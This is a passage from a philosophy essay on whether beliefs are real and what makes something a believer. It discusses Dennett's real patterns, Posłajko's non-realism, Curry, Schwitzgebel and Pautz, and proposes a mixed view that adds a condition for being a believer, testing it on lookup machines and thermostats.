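A realist can answer that all three representations may belong to one broader type. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a child and a physicist who both believe that the moon's gravity causes the tides. The physicist can say far more about it, but for some purposes they have the same belief. Moore also argues that cognitive scientists use a concept of belief that philosophers have abstracted from the many ways people use the word. Scientists can go on refining this concept, so we should expect some mismatch with everyday speech.

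Curry will ask what makes these different states belong to one type, if not our habit of describing them in the same words. A psychofunctionalist can answer that they fall under the same psychological laws. If Mo, Delia and Roger would all infer from their representations that they shouldn't gulp the drink, and would all be surprised to find it cold, then a scientist has a reason independent of how anyone talks to group the representations together. This seems a good answer in principle, but it relies on laws that psychologists have yet to establish.

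Curry also argues that the same inner states can go with different beliefs, using an example adapted from Dennett. Ella is in despair and says that she wants to die. Brown and Jones know everything about how she is disposed to act, think and feel. Brown, who usually takes people at their word, thinks she believes that she ought to end her life. Jones has a theory that evolution has made people incapable of believing this, so he thinks she is confused about what she believes. Curry stipulates that the two men's methods predict people's behaviour equally well. He concludes that Ella has one belief relative to Brown and a different one relative to Jones.

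A realist will say that at least one of the men is wrong. If Ella has an inner sentence meaning that she ought to end her life, and her mind uses it as it uses her other beliefs, then Jones has a bad theory. Curry grants that the theory may be bad, but he thinks people's actual ways of ascribing beliefs determine which attitudes others have, however flawed those ways are. Human colour vision is also flawed, since it misses much of the spectrum, but it determines which colours things have for us.

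The example is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share Curry's view. He assumes that no further fact about Ella's inner organisation could show that Brown or Jones is right, which the realist denies. The café example is stronger, because everyone can agree that the three people have the same belief but differ inside.

Curry also imagines creatures in a world where nobody ascribes beliefs. He thinks they could have evolved inner states that represent their surroundings and guide their actions, but would have no attitudes of belief. To a representationalist, these sound like creatures with beliefs that nobody talks about. She can allow that something depends on the existence of people who ascribe beliefs, but she will deny that belief does.

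### From human beings to other believers

Even if psychologists eventually show that human beliefs are inner sentences that obey certain laws, it isn't obvious what would follow about Jordan, who reacts to plaid dungarees just as Trina does but works quite differently inside. If "belief" names whatever inner state humans turn out to have, as "gold" names a substance with a particular atomic structure, then Jordan may have no beliefs. But denying Jordan beliefs on this ground looks like the chauvinism that Block warned against when he described his Martians.

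The laws that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose seem especially unsuitable as a test for every possible believer. On their favoured version of dissonance theory, people feel discomfort because they believe that they are good, clever and consistent. An alien without such a high opinion of itself might feel no dissonance, and it would be strange to conclude that it believed nothing. Automatic acceptance of statements does not seem essential to belief either. Porot and Mandelbaum argue from experiments that people do accept statements automatically, as Spinoza thought, but on Descartes's rival view people still have beliefs without doing so.

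They could reply that people once wondered whether water was an element, even though nothing could be water without being made of hydrogen and oxygen. Similarly, experiments might reveal something essential to belief that we couldn't have known in advance. But this again assumes that "belief" works like the name of a substance. An example that Curry takes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny suggests that we often use the word more loosely. A bat finds a mouse by listening for echoes and an owl finds it mainly by sight, but we can say that both believe there is a mouse in the grass.

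A realist could avoid these problems by requiring much less of a believer. It would need inner states that represent how things are and that combine with one another in many different inferences and actions, but any laws could govern how it acquires and changes those states. Jordan and Block's Martians might well meet this condition. The lookup machine wouldn't, because each of its entries is used at only one point in one possible conversation. But experiments on human beings can't show that every believer must meet the condition. To show that, the realist must argue that nothing could act on a belief unless the inner state that produces the action could also contribute to other actions.

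## Whether ascribed beliefs are real

If nothing inside people corresponds to their beliefs one by one, beliefs may seem to be fictions that we use to predict one another. In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that talk of beliefs belongs to a failed theory of behaviour, and that strictly speaking there are no beliefs. Fictionalists think we should keep talking about beliefs but treat this talk as a useful story.

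*Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a special issue of Studia Semiotyczne on Posłajko's book of the same name, reports his objection that fictionalism may refute itself. We believe a weather report but only imagine the events of a novel. The fictionalist seems to need this difference to explain what she means by a story, but she holds that believing is itself part of the story.

Other philosophers deny that beliefs are inner states but do not call them fictions. Whether they can do both depends on what it takes for something to be real, and they have proposed several tests for this.

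### The pattern in the log

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity isn't one of its parts, but it helps us work out when the chair will tip over. He contrasts centres of gravity with a point that is just as well defined but has no use, "Dennett's lost sock center", which is the middle of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost.

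A fiction can be useful too, so Dennett also needs a way to tell whether a pattern is really there. He draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who counts a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series written out in full. For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if a description that uses it is shorter than the data written out in full, even if nobody ever finds that description.

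Suppose someone checks a lamp once a minute for 256 minutes and writes 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The full log takes 256 bits, or binary digits. It repeats 1100 over and over, except that five entries are the opposite of what we would expect. We can describe it by stating the rule and listing the exceptions:

- We allow 16 bits for the rule "repeat 1100".
- We need 8 bits to say how many exceptions there are.
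- Each exception takes 8 bits, because eight binary digits can pick out any one of 256 places. Five exceptions therefore take 40 bits.

The total is 64 bits, a quarter of the length of the log, so the pattern is real despite the noise. With 29 exceptions, this method would need 256 bits and save nothing, though a better one might still save something. If the lamp were equally likely to be on or off at every check, we wouldn't expect any method to help. The length of a description also depends on the language we use, but this matters less as the log gets longer.

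Someone who only wants to predict the lamp could ignore the exceptions, use the 16-bit rule and be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. Dennett thinks that ascribing beliefs involves a similar trade-off. If we know that Trina thinks plaid dungarees are hideous, we can predict a good deal about her with little effort, and we accept some mistakes.

We can't tell from the log what controls the lamp. It could be a clockwork timer, a child at the switch, or a computer that looks up each setting in a stored list of 256 entries. The pattern in the log is the same in all three cases. If having beliefs is just a matter of showing this kind of pattern, the lookup machine can have them, as Aunt Bertha can.

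Dennett thinks that an orderly pattern in someone's behaviour need not come from an equally orderly process inside her. In a passage that Zawidzki quotes in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, he says that many small causes can together produce the order, because natural selection preserves good designs. Creatures can come to follow wise rules of thought without containing any statement of those rules, just as a bird's wing contains no statement of the principles of aerodynamics.

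### Two equally good patterns

Suppose three of the lamp's five exceptions fall at minutes 70, 140 and 210. A second observer adds to the rule that every seventieth minute the lamp does the opposite of what we would otherwise expect. If this takes her another 24 bits, her rule is 40 bits long, but she has only two exceptions left to list. Her description takes 40 + 8 + 16 = 64 bits, the same as the first observer's. The two observers agree about every entry in the log but disagree about which entries are noise, and they make different predictions about minute 280.

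The lamp's later behaviour may favour one description, or both may make wrong predictions equally often, so that neither ever becomes shorter than the other. Dennett accepts that the same could happen with beliefs. Two interpreters might ascribe different beliefs to someone, and even predict different behaviour, with "no deeper fact of the matter" to settle which beliefs she really had. This is more radical than the indeterminacy Davidson illustrates with temperature scales, because switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the forecast.

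A realist will want to open the lamp. If she finds a cog that turns once every seventy minutes, she will say the second observer was right. Dennett can agree that the cog is excellent evidence of what the lamp will do at minute 280. But if she finds only a tangle of wires, with no part that corresponds to either observer's rule, she can't tell from looking inside which rule was correct. Psychologists may discover that people are more like the lamp with the cog, in which case Dennett would have fewer ties to accept. But his test alone gives us no reason to expect that every tie can be broken.

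### Existing without being real

In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Posłajko sets a higher standard for reality but makes existence easy to establish. Following the philosopher Amie Thomasson, he thinks we can find out whether a kind of thing exists by working out when the word for it applies and then checking whether it ever does. Trina's reactions to plaid dungarees are enough for us to say truly that she believes they are hideous, so at least one belief exists.

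To say what makes something real, Posłajko adapts David Lewis's distinction between natural and non-natural properties. Lewis counted any collection of possible objects as a property, even one as arbitrary as being either a teapot or a bishop. Natural properties are the few that mark genuine similarities, and some are more natural than others. Posłajko treats a property as real if it is reasonably natural, which he judges in three ways:

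1. Things that have the property are objectively similar, so that we can make surprising generalisations about them. Philosophers call such properties projectible.
2. The property plays a part in causal explanations.
3. We can explain the property in terms of more fundamental ones.

Posłajko argues that beliefs probably fail on all three counts. Stephen Stich's example of Mrs T illustrates the difficulty with the first. She still says that President McKinley was assassinated, but she has lost so much of her memory that she no longer knows who McKinley was or what assassination is. It is hard to say whether she shares a belief with a historian who says the same thing. Posłajko also thinks that psychologists have no common criteria for detecting beliefs. On the second count, he argues that whatever in the brain causes a person to act seems to fit several of the beliefs we might ascribe to that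 person equally well. On the third, he finds serious problems in every attempt to explain in physical or biological terms how a belief comes to be about anything.

Zawidzki complains that Posłajko's book doesn't say how unnatural beliefs are supposed to be. Posłajko's reply to his critics, *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, compares beliefs to heads of state. Heads of state certainly exist, and diplomats have good reason to keep track of them. But some are near-dictators and others mainly attend ceremonies, and he sees no interesting generalisations that cover them all. He places belief in a similar position, less natural than money but more natural than completely arbitrary collections.

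Defining belief by its role doesn't by itself count against it. Posłajko points out that we also define predators by what they do, yet they seem to have many other features in common, whereas valves share little beyond being valves. On present evidence, he thinks people who believe the same thing are more like valves, but he accepts that psychologists could show otherwise.

Witold Hensel, writing in Studia Semiotyczne, doubts that we can settle whether belief is real by asking whether it is a natural kind. If we require natural kinds to have hidden essences, we exclude many categories that scientists use successfully. If we require only that they support generalisations, we may include categories that depend on human conventions, and then a natural kind no longer seems guaranteed to be real. Posłajko answers that we should concentrate on why philosophers cared about the question, which was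 to find out whether any states have contents that can be true or false and also cause behaviour. If none do, he thinks the anti-realist has won, even if scientists use the word "belief" for something else.

### Betting on other people's beliefs

In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Curry accepts Posłajko's definition of reality for the sake of argument and claims that ascribed beliefs meet it. He imagines that Alicja says her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. If she is right, she can predict how they will bet on a match and make money by betting on their bets. If she is wrong, her predictions will be much less accurate.

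Curry contrasts this with accusations of witchcraft, which had terrible effects that we can explain without supposing that any of the accused were witches. We can't explain Alicja's success in the same way, because it depends on her being right about Jan and Lena. Posłajko already agrees that people often ascribe beliefs correctly, so Curry concludes that our reasons for thinking beliefs exist are also reasons for thinking they are real.

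In his view, Jan and Lena are alike because what they do, think and feel fits Alicja's model of someone who thinks Poland will qualify. He doesn't claim that they have anything in common internally. He compares beliefs to poisons, which may have nothing in common chemically but all harm living things. Poisons are real enough to kill us, and we can explain how from the chemistry of each substance and the physiology of its victims. Similarly, he expects psychologists to explain beliefs by studying both the people who have them and the people who ascribe them.

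Posłajko replies that Curry confuses being truly ascribable with being projectible. Many people are heads of state, but it doesn't follow that there are any surprising generalisations about them. Posłajko is right that a property can be truly ascribed without being projectible. But Curry also argues that true ascriptions help us predict things, and this seems to hold even for heads of state, whom we can expect to have bodyguards and a motorcade.

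Posłajko could say that such predictions only spell out what the role involves. But the same objection could also be made to Curry's comparison with poison, since being harmful is what makes a substance a poison. To meet Posłajko's first condition, Curry needs generalisations about believers that do more than spell out the role. He admits that he has no "knockdown proof", but he sees no good reason to assume that beliefs are unreal until someone provides one.

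Such generalisations may be hard to find. In an example that Posłajko takes from Crispin Wright, two people believe that the sea is cold, but one shows it by refusing to bathe and the other by plunging in, because he likes cold water. Posłajko concludes that we can infer very little about someone from this belief alone. Curry can answer that we rarely use one belief alone. Alicja also knows that her friends like to bet, and she can infer a good deal from this and their belief together. But this makes it harder to say how much of her success is due to the belief itself.

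### Mechanisms outside the head

Zawidzki thinks Posłajko applies his test too strictly to belief. Money depends on what people believe and want, so we can't explain it in physical terms without first explaining their minds. If we still count money as natural because economists can make surprising predictions about it, we should count belief as natural for the same reason. Detectives, for example, can trick a suspect into incriminating himself by keeping track of what he does and doesn't know.

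Zawidzki also considers Richard Boyd's stricter account of natural kinds. On this account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, as natural selection keeps together the typical features of a species. According to Zawidzki, Posłajko looks for such a mechanism only among the computations in people's heads. Zawidzki suggests two other places to look.

Dennett suggests that natural selection tends to produce creatures that behave sensibly, and so creatures that we can interpret as having beliefs. When we predict a chess computer's moves by asking what the best move would be, we succeed because of its programmers' work rather than natural selection.

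The other comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that making a claim commits a speaker to further claims. If a woman says that Cleveland is north of Columbus, others will expect her to agree that Columbus is south of Cleveland, and to drive north from Columbus to get to Cleveland, and they will correct her if she doesn't. Over time this makes people more consistent, and so easier to predict from what they say they believe.

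Neither mechanism is reliable enough for Zawidzki's argument. He acknowledges that natural selection doesn't always produce the best design, and he points out elsewhere that we may keep ascribing a belief to someone whose behaviour conflicts with it. If someone says a team will lose and then bets on it to win, we can ask her to explain herself or change her bet, instead of deciding that she never believed it would lose. Posłajko thinks this fits badly with the idea that we can predict a great deal from people's beliefs. But a norm that people sometimes break can still make them more predictable, as rules about which side of the road to drive on do.

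### Whether the ordinary concept is mistaken

Posłajko also claims that most people are mistaken about belief because they assume that beliefs are inner causes. He thinks we should revise the concept by dropping this assumption. Mölder agrees that beliefs are not natural kinds, but thinks someone can be an anti-realist without finding fault with the ordinary concept.

He distinguishes what beliefs are from what people commit themselves to when they talk about them. If beliefs are not natural kinds, people are wrong about this only if they assume that they are. Someone could also think that beliefs are natural kinds although the ordinary concept leaves this out, much as people could talk about water before they knew its chemistry. So a mismatch between the concept and the facts is neither necessary nor sufficient for anti-realism.

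Mölder argues that the third claim also makes Posłajko's position unstable. Before the revision, the concept implies something false about believers, so ordinary ascriptions seem to be false, as Churchland thought. After the revision, the concept fits the facts, which looks like realism by Posłajko's own standard. His position would change because people had changed how they talk, even though believers had stayed the same.

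Posłajko concedes that one could deny the reality of beliefs without accusing anyone of a mistake. He makes the accusation to preserve Churchland's idea that we make an important error in how we think about our minds. But he considers the error partial, because people usually apply the word "belief" correctly, based on what others say and do, and go wrong only when they infer that a particular inner state must be responsible for that behavior.

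The revision means Mölder must explain why we would still ascribe beliefs if they no longer helped to explain what people do. He avoids this problem by distinguishing being causally relevant from being a cause. We can say that a flask cracked because the water in it was boiling, although particular molecules did the damage. From this explanation we learn that some molecules or other were moving fast enough to crack it. Similarly, he thinks we can learn from the mention of a belief that some brain process caused the action, without the belief itself being that process.

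Schwitzgebel thinks that if Posłajko accepts dispositionalism as one reasonable way to make the ordinary concept of belief precise, the two of them disagree mainly about the importance of conscious experience and how much respect everyday categories deserve. Fish, for example, are an everyday category that doesn't form a single branch of the evolutionary tree, since a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. Few people would conclude that fish aren't real, and Schwitzgebel likewise considers beliefs "real enough".

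Schwitzgebel and Posłajko have different views of what matters about belief, though their disagreement may look verbal, partly because Schwitzgebel's standard is more relaxed. Posłajko thinks philosophers care whether anything both causes things and has content, while Schwitzgebel thinks we care about what people would do, feel and infer. Both could be right, since everyone is interested in what people would do, feel and infer, but mainly theorists are interested in whether anything has both causal power and content.

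### Reality and inner mechanism

None of these tests directly shows whether a believer's inner mechanism matters. Someone can call beliefs real and still think that any mechanism will do, or call them unreal because she has found no suitable mechanism.

| Position | Test of reality | Are beliefs real? | Does inner mechanism matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | The pattern allows a shorter description of the data | Yes, as patterns | Not to whether the pattern is there |
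| Posłajko | The property is reasonably natural | Probably not, though they exist | It could make beliefs real, but true ascriptions don't require it |
| Curry | The same, but the similarities can lie in how people interpret one another | Yes | Not to the beliefs people ascribe |
| Zawidzki | A mechanism keeps the kind together | Yes, if we revise the concept | Only if we insist that beliefs are inner causes |
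| Mölder | The property is natural | No, but ascriptions can be true | Explanations need some process in the brain, but not a particular kind |
| Schwitzgebel | The pattern exists and matters to us | Real enough | No, provided it supports the right dispositions |

Posłajko takes inner states that cause behaviour as the clearest example of what would make beliefs real, but he thinks we already ascribe beliefs truly without knowing whether there are such states. He says that a philosopher with his kind of view can deny that an apparent believer has beliefs only by pointing to what it is or isn't disposed to do.

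Posłajko also counts some dispositionalists as realists. Brice Bantegnie suggests that the dispositions involved in a belief might cluster in a lawlike way, and might also have an underlying basis that explains them. Posłajko places a view that makes only the first claim near the middle of his spectrum, and calls it unequivocally realist if it also makes the second. Requiring a basis makes something inside the believer relevant, but leaves open whether a very simple mechanism, such as a stored table, could be that basis.

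Curry separates ascribed beliefs from any inner states that cognitive scientists may call beliefs. If a scientist found that Jordan had none of those inner states, Curry could still say that Jordan believes dungarees are hideous.

Posłajko's comparison with heads of state is also compatible with a condition he doesn't impose. Someone becomes a head of state because other people give her that status, but a constitution may restrict eligibility to adult citizens. Similarly, something's inner organisation might determine whether it can have beliefs at all, even if ascription determines which beliefs it has.

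## Ascribed beliefs, constrained believers

We can write this mixed view as a rule with two clauses:

*x* believes that *p* if and only if

1. *x* meets condition C, and
2. the best interpretation of *x* ascribes to *x* the belief that *p*.

C stands for the condition something must meet to have any beliefs, and anyone who holds the view has to say what that condition is. If Jordan doesn't meet C, Jordan has no opinion about plaid dungarees or anything else, however easily we can interpret Jordan's behavior. If Jordan does meet C, the best interpretation settles whether Jordan finds the dungarees hideous.

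The rule appeals to people torn between two kinds of example. The three people in Curry's café share a belief about hot coffee although they represent it differently, which suggests that inner states don't fix what people believe. But many people can't accept that the lookup machine believes anything, however sensible its replies. Someone who holds the mixed view can accept both judgements.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an interpretation best. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, compares Williams, who favours the interpretation that makes an agent most rational, with Timothy Williamson, who favours the one on which the agent knows most. Siantonas favours the one on which the agent is best disposed to know things. Suppose that on one interpretation a traveller believes the station's timetable boards, and on another he believes what he overhears the staff saying. The boards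 are the better source, even if they are sometimes wrong and the staff sometimes right, so by this standard the first interpretation is more likely to be correct. All three are standards for interpreting an agent, and a supporter of the mixed view can adopt any of them and use C to say what counts as an agent.

### Who holds the mixed view

The philosopher Andy Clark has defended something very close to it, which he calls "dog-legged realism". According to Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark first asks whether something is a suitable candidate for having beliefs. To qualify, it must grasp the concepts we use to describe its beliefs and have a conscious mental life. If it does, we turn the corner of the dog-leg and ascribe particular beliefs to it, without looking for a separate inner state for each.

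Clark also wants beliefs to cause actions. On his account, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich objects with a case like that of the man who had two good reasons to go west. Inspector Clouseau believes that a butler's train was out of service and infers that the butler is lying. Without that belief, Clouseau might have remembered that the butler's hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. This is a good objection to Clark's account of causes, but it doesn't affect his idea of checking for a candidate believer before ascribing beliefs.

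Clark's demand for concepts seems more doubtful. Curry's dissertation describes a cat, Anouk, who believes that it is dinner time. Anouk probably can't tell dinner from a late lunch, so a strict version of the demand would deny her this belief. If Clark relaxes the demand enough for her to meet it, grasping a concept may amount to little more than behaving in a way that we can interpret using that concept. The demand also varies with the belief, so it is not purely a condition on being a believer.

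Otherwise we have to reconstruct the mixed view from philosophers who hold parts of it. Wilfrid Sellars thought that when we attribute a thought to someone, we treat her as a person who can have reasons. According to *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, he also thought we thereby attribute to her a control system that does something like inference. David Lewis combined charitable interpretation with functionalism, and Williams requires a distinct inner state for each core belief. But all three might think inner organisation matters for more than who is a believer. Byrne leaves room for a condition like C when he says we can tell the interpreter about anything that would disqualify her subject, but he rejects the account of belief he is making room for.

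### A list of impostors

The least demanding version of C requires only that nothing disqualifies *x*. We normally accept that something that behaves like a believer is one, unless we learn something unusual about it. So C could be a list of the discoveries that would change our minds, such as that *x* is remotely controlled or works by table lookup.

Both entries need refining. A ban on remote control would exclude from the believers a woman whose own brain operates her body by radio. We could ban only control by other thinkers, but that would bring back Byrne's regress of Martians, Venusians and Plutonians. A ban on table lookup would need a limit on how much lookup is allowed, since most of us remember that seven eights are fifty-six without working it out.

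Even a corrected list would let in things nobody had thought to exclude. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but that you can trick it into taking the second-best. He protected Dennett's water pump by making another path more obvious. Nobody operates lightning by remote control, and it doesn't consult a table, so the list doesn't exclude it. If the electrician's way of thinking counts as an interpretation, the rule implies that lightning has beliefs. We could add lightning to the list, but that wouldn't explain why it shouldn't count as a believer.

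### The thermostat that knows about Winnipeg

One problem with counting lightning as a believer is that nothing inside it seems to stand for the pump or the ground. So we might require a believer to have an inner organisation that represents the world. Dennett seems to come close to this requirement in *True Believers* when he writes that his test "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". He explains this constraint by imagining a thermostat that is gradually improved.

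We might grant an ordinary thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold and that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of a room or a boiler. If we connected it to different equipment, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett suggests we should say at most that it believes the A is too F, where A and F could stand for almost anything.

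We then give the device more ways to find out about the temperature: an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. We also have it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. These additions make its interior much more complicated, and each of its belief-like states can now contribute to many more conclusions. They also make the device harder to use for anything except heating a room. Eventually there is only one practical way to interpret it, and Dennett says that it then has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

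But Dennett thinks that anything we can interpret so richly will need a complicated interior, so the constraint follows from interpretation and is not an extra condition in his test. On his view, we first find that the intentional strategy works on a system, and so ascribe beliefs to it, before we try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. He says that only their role in regulating the system's behaviour could make them representations. He also denies that there is any "magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world, since even the simplest one does so to a small extent. If C required representations only in this sense, it would exclude nothing that clause 2 lets in.

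A supporter of the mixed view therefore needs an account of representation that doesn't depend on interpretation. She could require inner states that vary with features of the world and that *x* can combine and reuse in many inferences and actions. This would exclude the ordinary thermostat and the lookup machine.

Dennett expects human beings to have something like this. When engineers make a system a little more versatile, for example by having it recognise ten per cent more words, its internal complexity can grow enormously. The brain somehow avoids this, so it must represent things economically, and the only model we have for how it could do so is a human language. Dennett concludes that some loose version of Fodor's language of thought is probably correct, although all the detailed versions so far have the same problem of runaway complexity. But, as in *Real Patterns*, he separates the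 claim that people's behaviour shows a real pattern from the further claim that a similar pattern in the brain produces it.

The condition has an awkward consequence if the further claim is false. In a passage Cameron quotes, Wittgenstein asks why the order in what we say and write should not "proceed, so to speak, out of chaos". Suppose scientists found no reusable representations in your oldest friend's brain. On this version of C, she would never have believed anything, including that you were her friend. It seems more reasonable to say that you had learned something surprising about how her beliefs worked.

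*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses another way to exclude the thermostat, the "unity condition". A hungry animal seeks food in many ways, in response to various sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just these cases. We can unify them by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. With a thermostat, the same mechanism explains every case, so there is nothing left for beliefs and desires to unify.

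This explains why we feel silly ascribing beliefs to thermostats, but it makes a poor C. If we used it as C, discovering a single circuit that produced all of a woman's food-seeking and nothing else would count against her wanting food. The lookup machine, however, seems to satisfy this C, because its remarks about food come from countless separate entries that share no mechanical feature its other entries lack.

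### Beliefs that explain actions

In *Causality, Interpretation and the Mind* (1994), William Child argues that we can understand belief through ascription and still hold that beliefs causally explain what people do. He doesn't think this forces us to treat beliefs as separate things that interact inside the head. Byrne recommends the book for its more sympathetic approach to these issues, but remarks that Child's interpretationist "comes in a bewildering variety of guises".

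We can use Child's idea to construct another version of C, though he does not propose it himself. On this version, a believer's behaviour must have inner causes that make it true that the believer acts because of what it believes. The condition is needed because beliefs should explain what someone does, not merely fit it.

If any inner cause will do, the condition excludes very little. Even the lookup machine meets it, because its table and search procedure cause its replies. Requiring a separate cause for each belief would exclude the machine, because each of its replies comes from an entry that covers the whole conversation so far, but it might also exclude us. William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon discuss connectionist networks, which are computer models of memory in which the same connections store everything the network has learned. In such a network, we can't point to one part that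 holds the information about the hotel and another that holds the information about the train. They argue that our common-sense idea of belief requires separate inner states, and is therefore incompatible with these models. If human memory works this way, a C that requires separate causes implies that nobody has ever believed anything.

Any version that mentions action also has trouble with Strawson's weather watchers, who have opinions about the weather but can't act on them. A supporter could say that belief requires only states that would cause action in a creature able to act. But the weather watchers have never had any way of acting, so it is hard to say what such a creature would do.

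### Conscious experience

Clark also demanded a conscious mental life, and several philosophers think that belief is closely connected with experience. Schwitzgebel imagines someone who acts as though she finds plaid dungarees hideous but feels secret delight whenever she sees a pair, or who experiences nothing except the sound of a trumpet. In either case, we would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous. If she had no experiences at all, she would be like a philosopher's zombie, and he expects people to disagree about whether zombies have beliefs. He thinks something without experience is at best an in-between believer, because it fits one important part of the stereotype for a belief but completely lacks another.

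Schwitzgebel's view doesn't quite fit the rule, because as it stands *x* either meets C or fails it. We could let C come in degrees, so that a zombie would be partly a believer. C would also have to require a capacity for experience rather than constant experience, or people would lose all their beliefs in dreamless sleep.

In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz (2021) combines Lewis's approach to interpretation with experience, arguing that conscious experiences help to determine what our other mental states are about. In one of his examples, Karl, a starving early human without language, tastes vanilla ice cream for the first time. He believes the white stuff is sweet and good, and he eats it for five minutes. Partway through, the sentences in his brain get mixed up for ten seconds. The sentence in his belief box now means that the stuff tastes bitter and disgusting,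 and the one in his desire box means that he will have this disgusting stuff in his mouth. He notices nothing and goes on eating.

On Fodor's theory, Karl briefly acquires a mad belief and a mad desire. Pautz thinks it is obvious that Karl believed throughout that the ice cream tasted good. He concludes that the beliefs of someone with conscious experiences can't change radically unless those experiences, or what the person is disposed consciously to do, also change. This principle applies only to individuals who have experiences, so someone who wants consciousness as C needs a further argument that nothing else has beliefs.

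Pautz gives a reason to think that experience is not itself a matter of interpretation. He imagines Harry and Sally, who come from different planets. When Harry looks at his blue sky, his brain goes into the same state as Sally's does when she looks at her yellow one. They have a baby who is born without eyes but with a complete visual cortex, and one day the baby's brain goes into this state. If the content of an experience depends on what the brain state has the function of detecting, nothing seems to settle whether the baby has a bluish or a yellowish hallucination, since its parents' populations have different histories. Pautz thinks it makes no sense to say that there is no answer. Ascriptivists such as Dennett, by contrast, accept that there is sometimes no answer to what a person believes. If both are right, the facts about experience are more definite than the facts about belief,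 and it is reasonable to treat them as constraints on interpretation.

Requiring believers to be conscious still groups together some cases that seem very different. A zombie with a human brain could work out a proof, spot a mistake in it and start again. It has everything that Block found lacking in the lookup machine, but this version of C excludes both for the same reason. And if searching a table somehow produced experiences, the machine would meet C, although its processing would be as simple as before. Block's objection to the machine must therefore be about something other than its lack of consciousness.

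### Five cases

We can apply the rule to some familiar cases. Someone could interpret each as having at least a few beliefs, even if the thermostat's are only about A and F, so the verdict depends on C. The alien is the one that recoils from dungarees, and the body is from Peacocke's example, in which a computer on Mars controls it using stored conditionals. A "yes" means *x* has beliefs if the version of C at the top of the column is correct.

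| | No known impostor | Reusable representations | A separate inner cause for each belief | Conscious experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human being | Yes | Probably | Not if memory works like a connectionist network | Yes |
| Alien | Yes, unless it uses a table | Depends on its architecture | Depends on its architecture | Yes, because Schwitzgebel stipulates it |
| Lookup machine | No | No | No | Presumably not |
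| Remote-controlled body | No | No | No | Presumably not |
| Ordinary thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No |

An old-fashioned thermostat can meet the condition that beliefs and desires be separate causes. A metal strip bends as the room cools, and a dial sets the temperature at which the boiler comes on. If we think of the strip as its belief and the dial as its desire, each contributes separately to what the thermostat does. The lookup machine can discuss Quine, but it has no parts that work together in this way. The condition can therefore exclude the lookup machine and admit a device with six beliefs, so a supporter would have to combine it with another condition, such as a demand for inference or experience.

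Only the version that requires consciousness gives a clear "yes" for both the human being and the alien and a clear "no" for the other three. But that is partly because Schwitzgebel stipulates that his alien has experiences. If we met a real alien, we would have to find out whether it had any, and we might not be able to tell from its behaviour.

### Trusting the interpreter about something else

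Byrne keeps a modest version of interpretivism as a last fallback. On this version, we can trust the Ideal Interpreter about whether *x* is a thinking being, but not about what *x* thinks. The mixed view has this the other way around.

Byrne sees some advantages in this fallback. The interpreter would presumably make the same judgement about any two physically identical cases, so the physical facts would be enough to guarantee that there are minds. The fallback also offers an answer to the problem of how we know that other people have minds. Byrne expects that an idealised version of himself would go on judging that you have one, and if so, you do. He compares the proposal with the Turing test, and notes that Turing made his test harder than necessary by requiring a machine to pass for a human being, when convincing the judge that it was a thinking thing should have been enough.

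The fallback and the mixed view need not conflict over the lookup machine, because we can tell the interpreter about the table and she may decide that the machine doesn't think. They conflict if she would count something that fails C as a thinker. For example, the zombie's proof might impress her so much that she called the zombie a thinker, and someone who required consciousness would have to say she was wrong.

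Byrne stopped trusting the interpreter about particular beliefs because of cases like the walker who glimpses a rabbit and gives no sign of it. Clause 2 of the mixed view will have the same problem if the best interpretation is whatever an onlooker would come up with. A supporter should instead follow Lewis and say that the best interpretation is the one that best fits everything *x* does and would do, whether or not anyone could discover it.

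### If mechanism decides who believes, why not what they believe?

Representationalists will find the mixed view unstable. Its supporter admits that a fact about Jordan's interior could show that Jordan has no beliefs, but ignores the interior when asking which beliefs Jordan has. This looks especially odd if C requires inner representations. Those representations presumably have contents of their own, so it seems natural to say that Jordan believes whatever they represent.

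She can reply that what makes something possible doesn't always determine the form it takes. A parrot that says "table" doesn't mean anything by it, presumably because of something about the parrot. A child who says "table" does mean a table, but the word has that meaning because of how English speakers use it, not because of some detail of the child's brain.

Pautz describes another case that supports this reply. Suppose Karl has a detector in his brain that responds only when there are exactly 167 things behind his head. When it responds, it produces an inner sentence that means "167 things are behind me", which makes him walk forward. On Fodor's theory, Karl seems to believe that there are exactly 167 things behind him. Pautz denies this, because Karl has no idea what is behind him and no way of thinking about large exact numbers. If Pautz is right, an inner representation can guide what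 someone does without his believing its content, so a believer might need representations even though we can't infer his beliefs from them. A committed representationalist may accept that Karl has the belief, or say that a sentence with so few uses doesn't belong in his belief box.

If C requires experience, the supporter needs a different reply, because Pautz thinks that experiences help to determine what people believe. The supporter should then concede that the facts that make someone a believer can also affect what she believes. A good interpretation of Karl has to fit his experiences, including how the ice cream tasted to him, but it also has to fit his behaviour and surroundings. The supporter can keep the ascriptive part of the view as long as no inner fact settles Karl's beliefs by itself.

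### Where does C come from?

A critic may suspect that supporters choose C to get the answers they want. They don't like the idea that a lookup machine has beliefs, so they write a condition that excludes it, and when someone thinks of a new machine they will write another. Cameron, who accepts that the lookup machine thinks, would say they should have questioned their intuitions instead.

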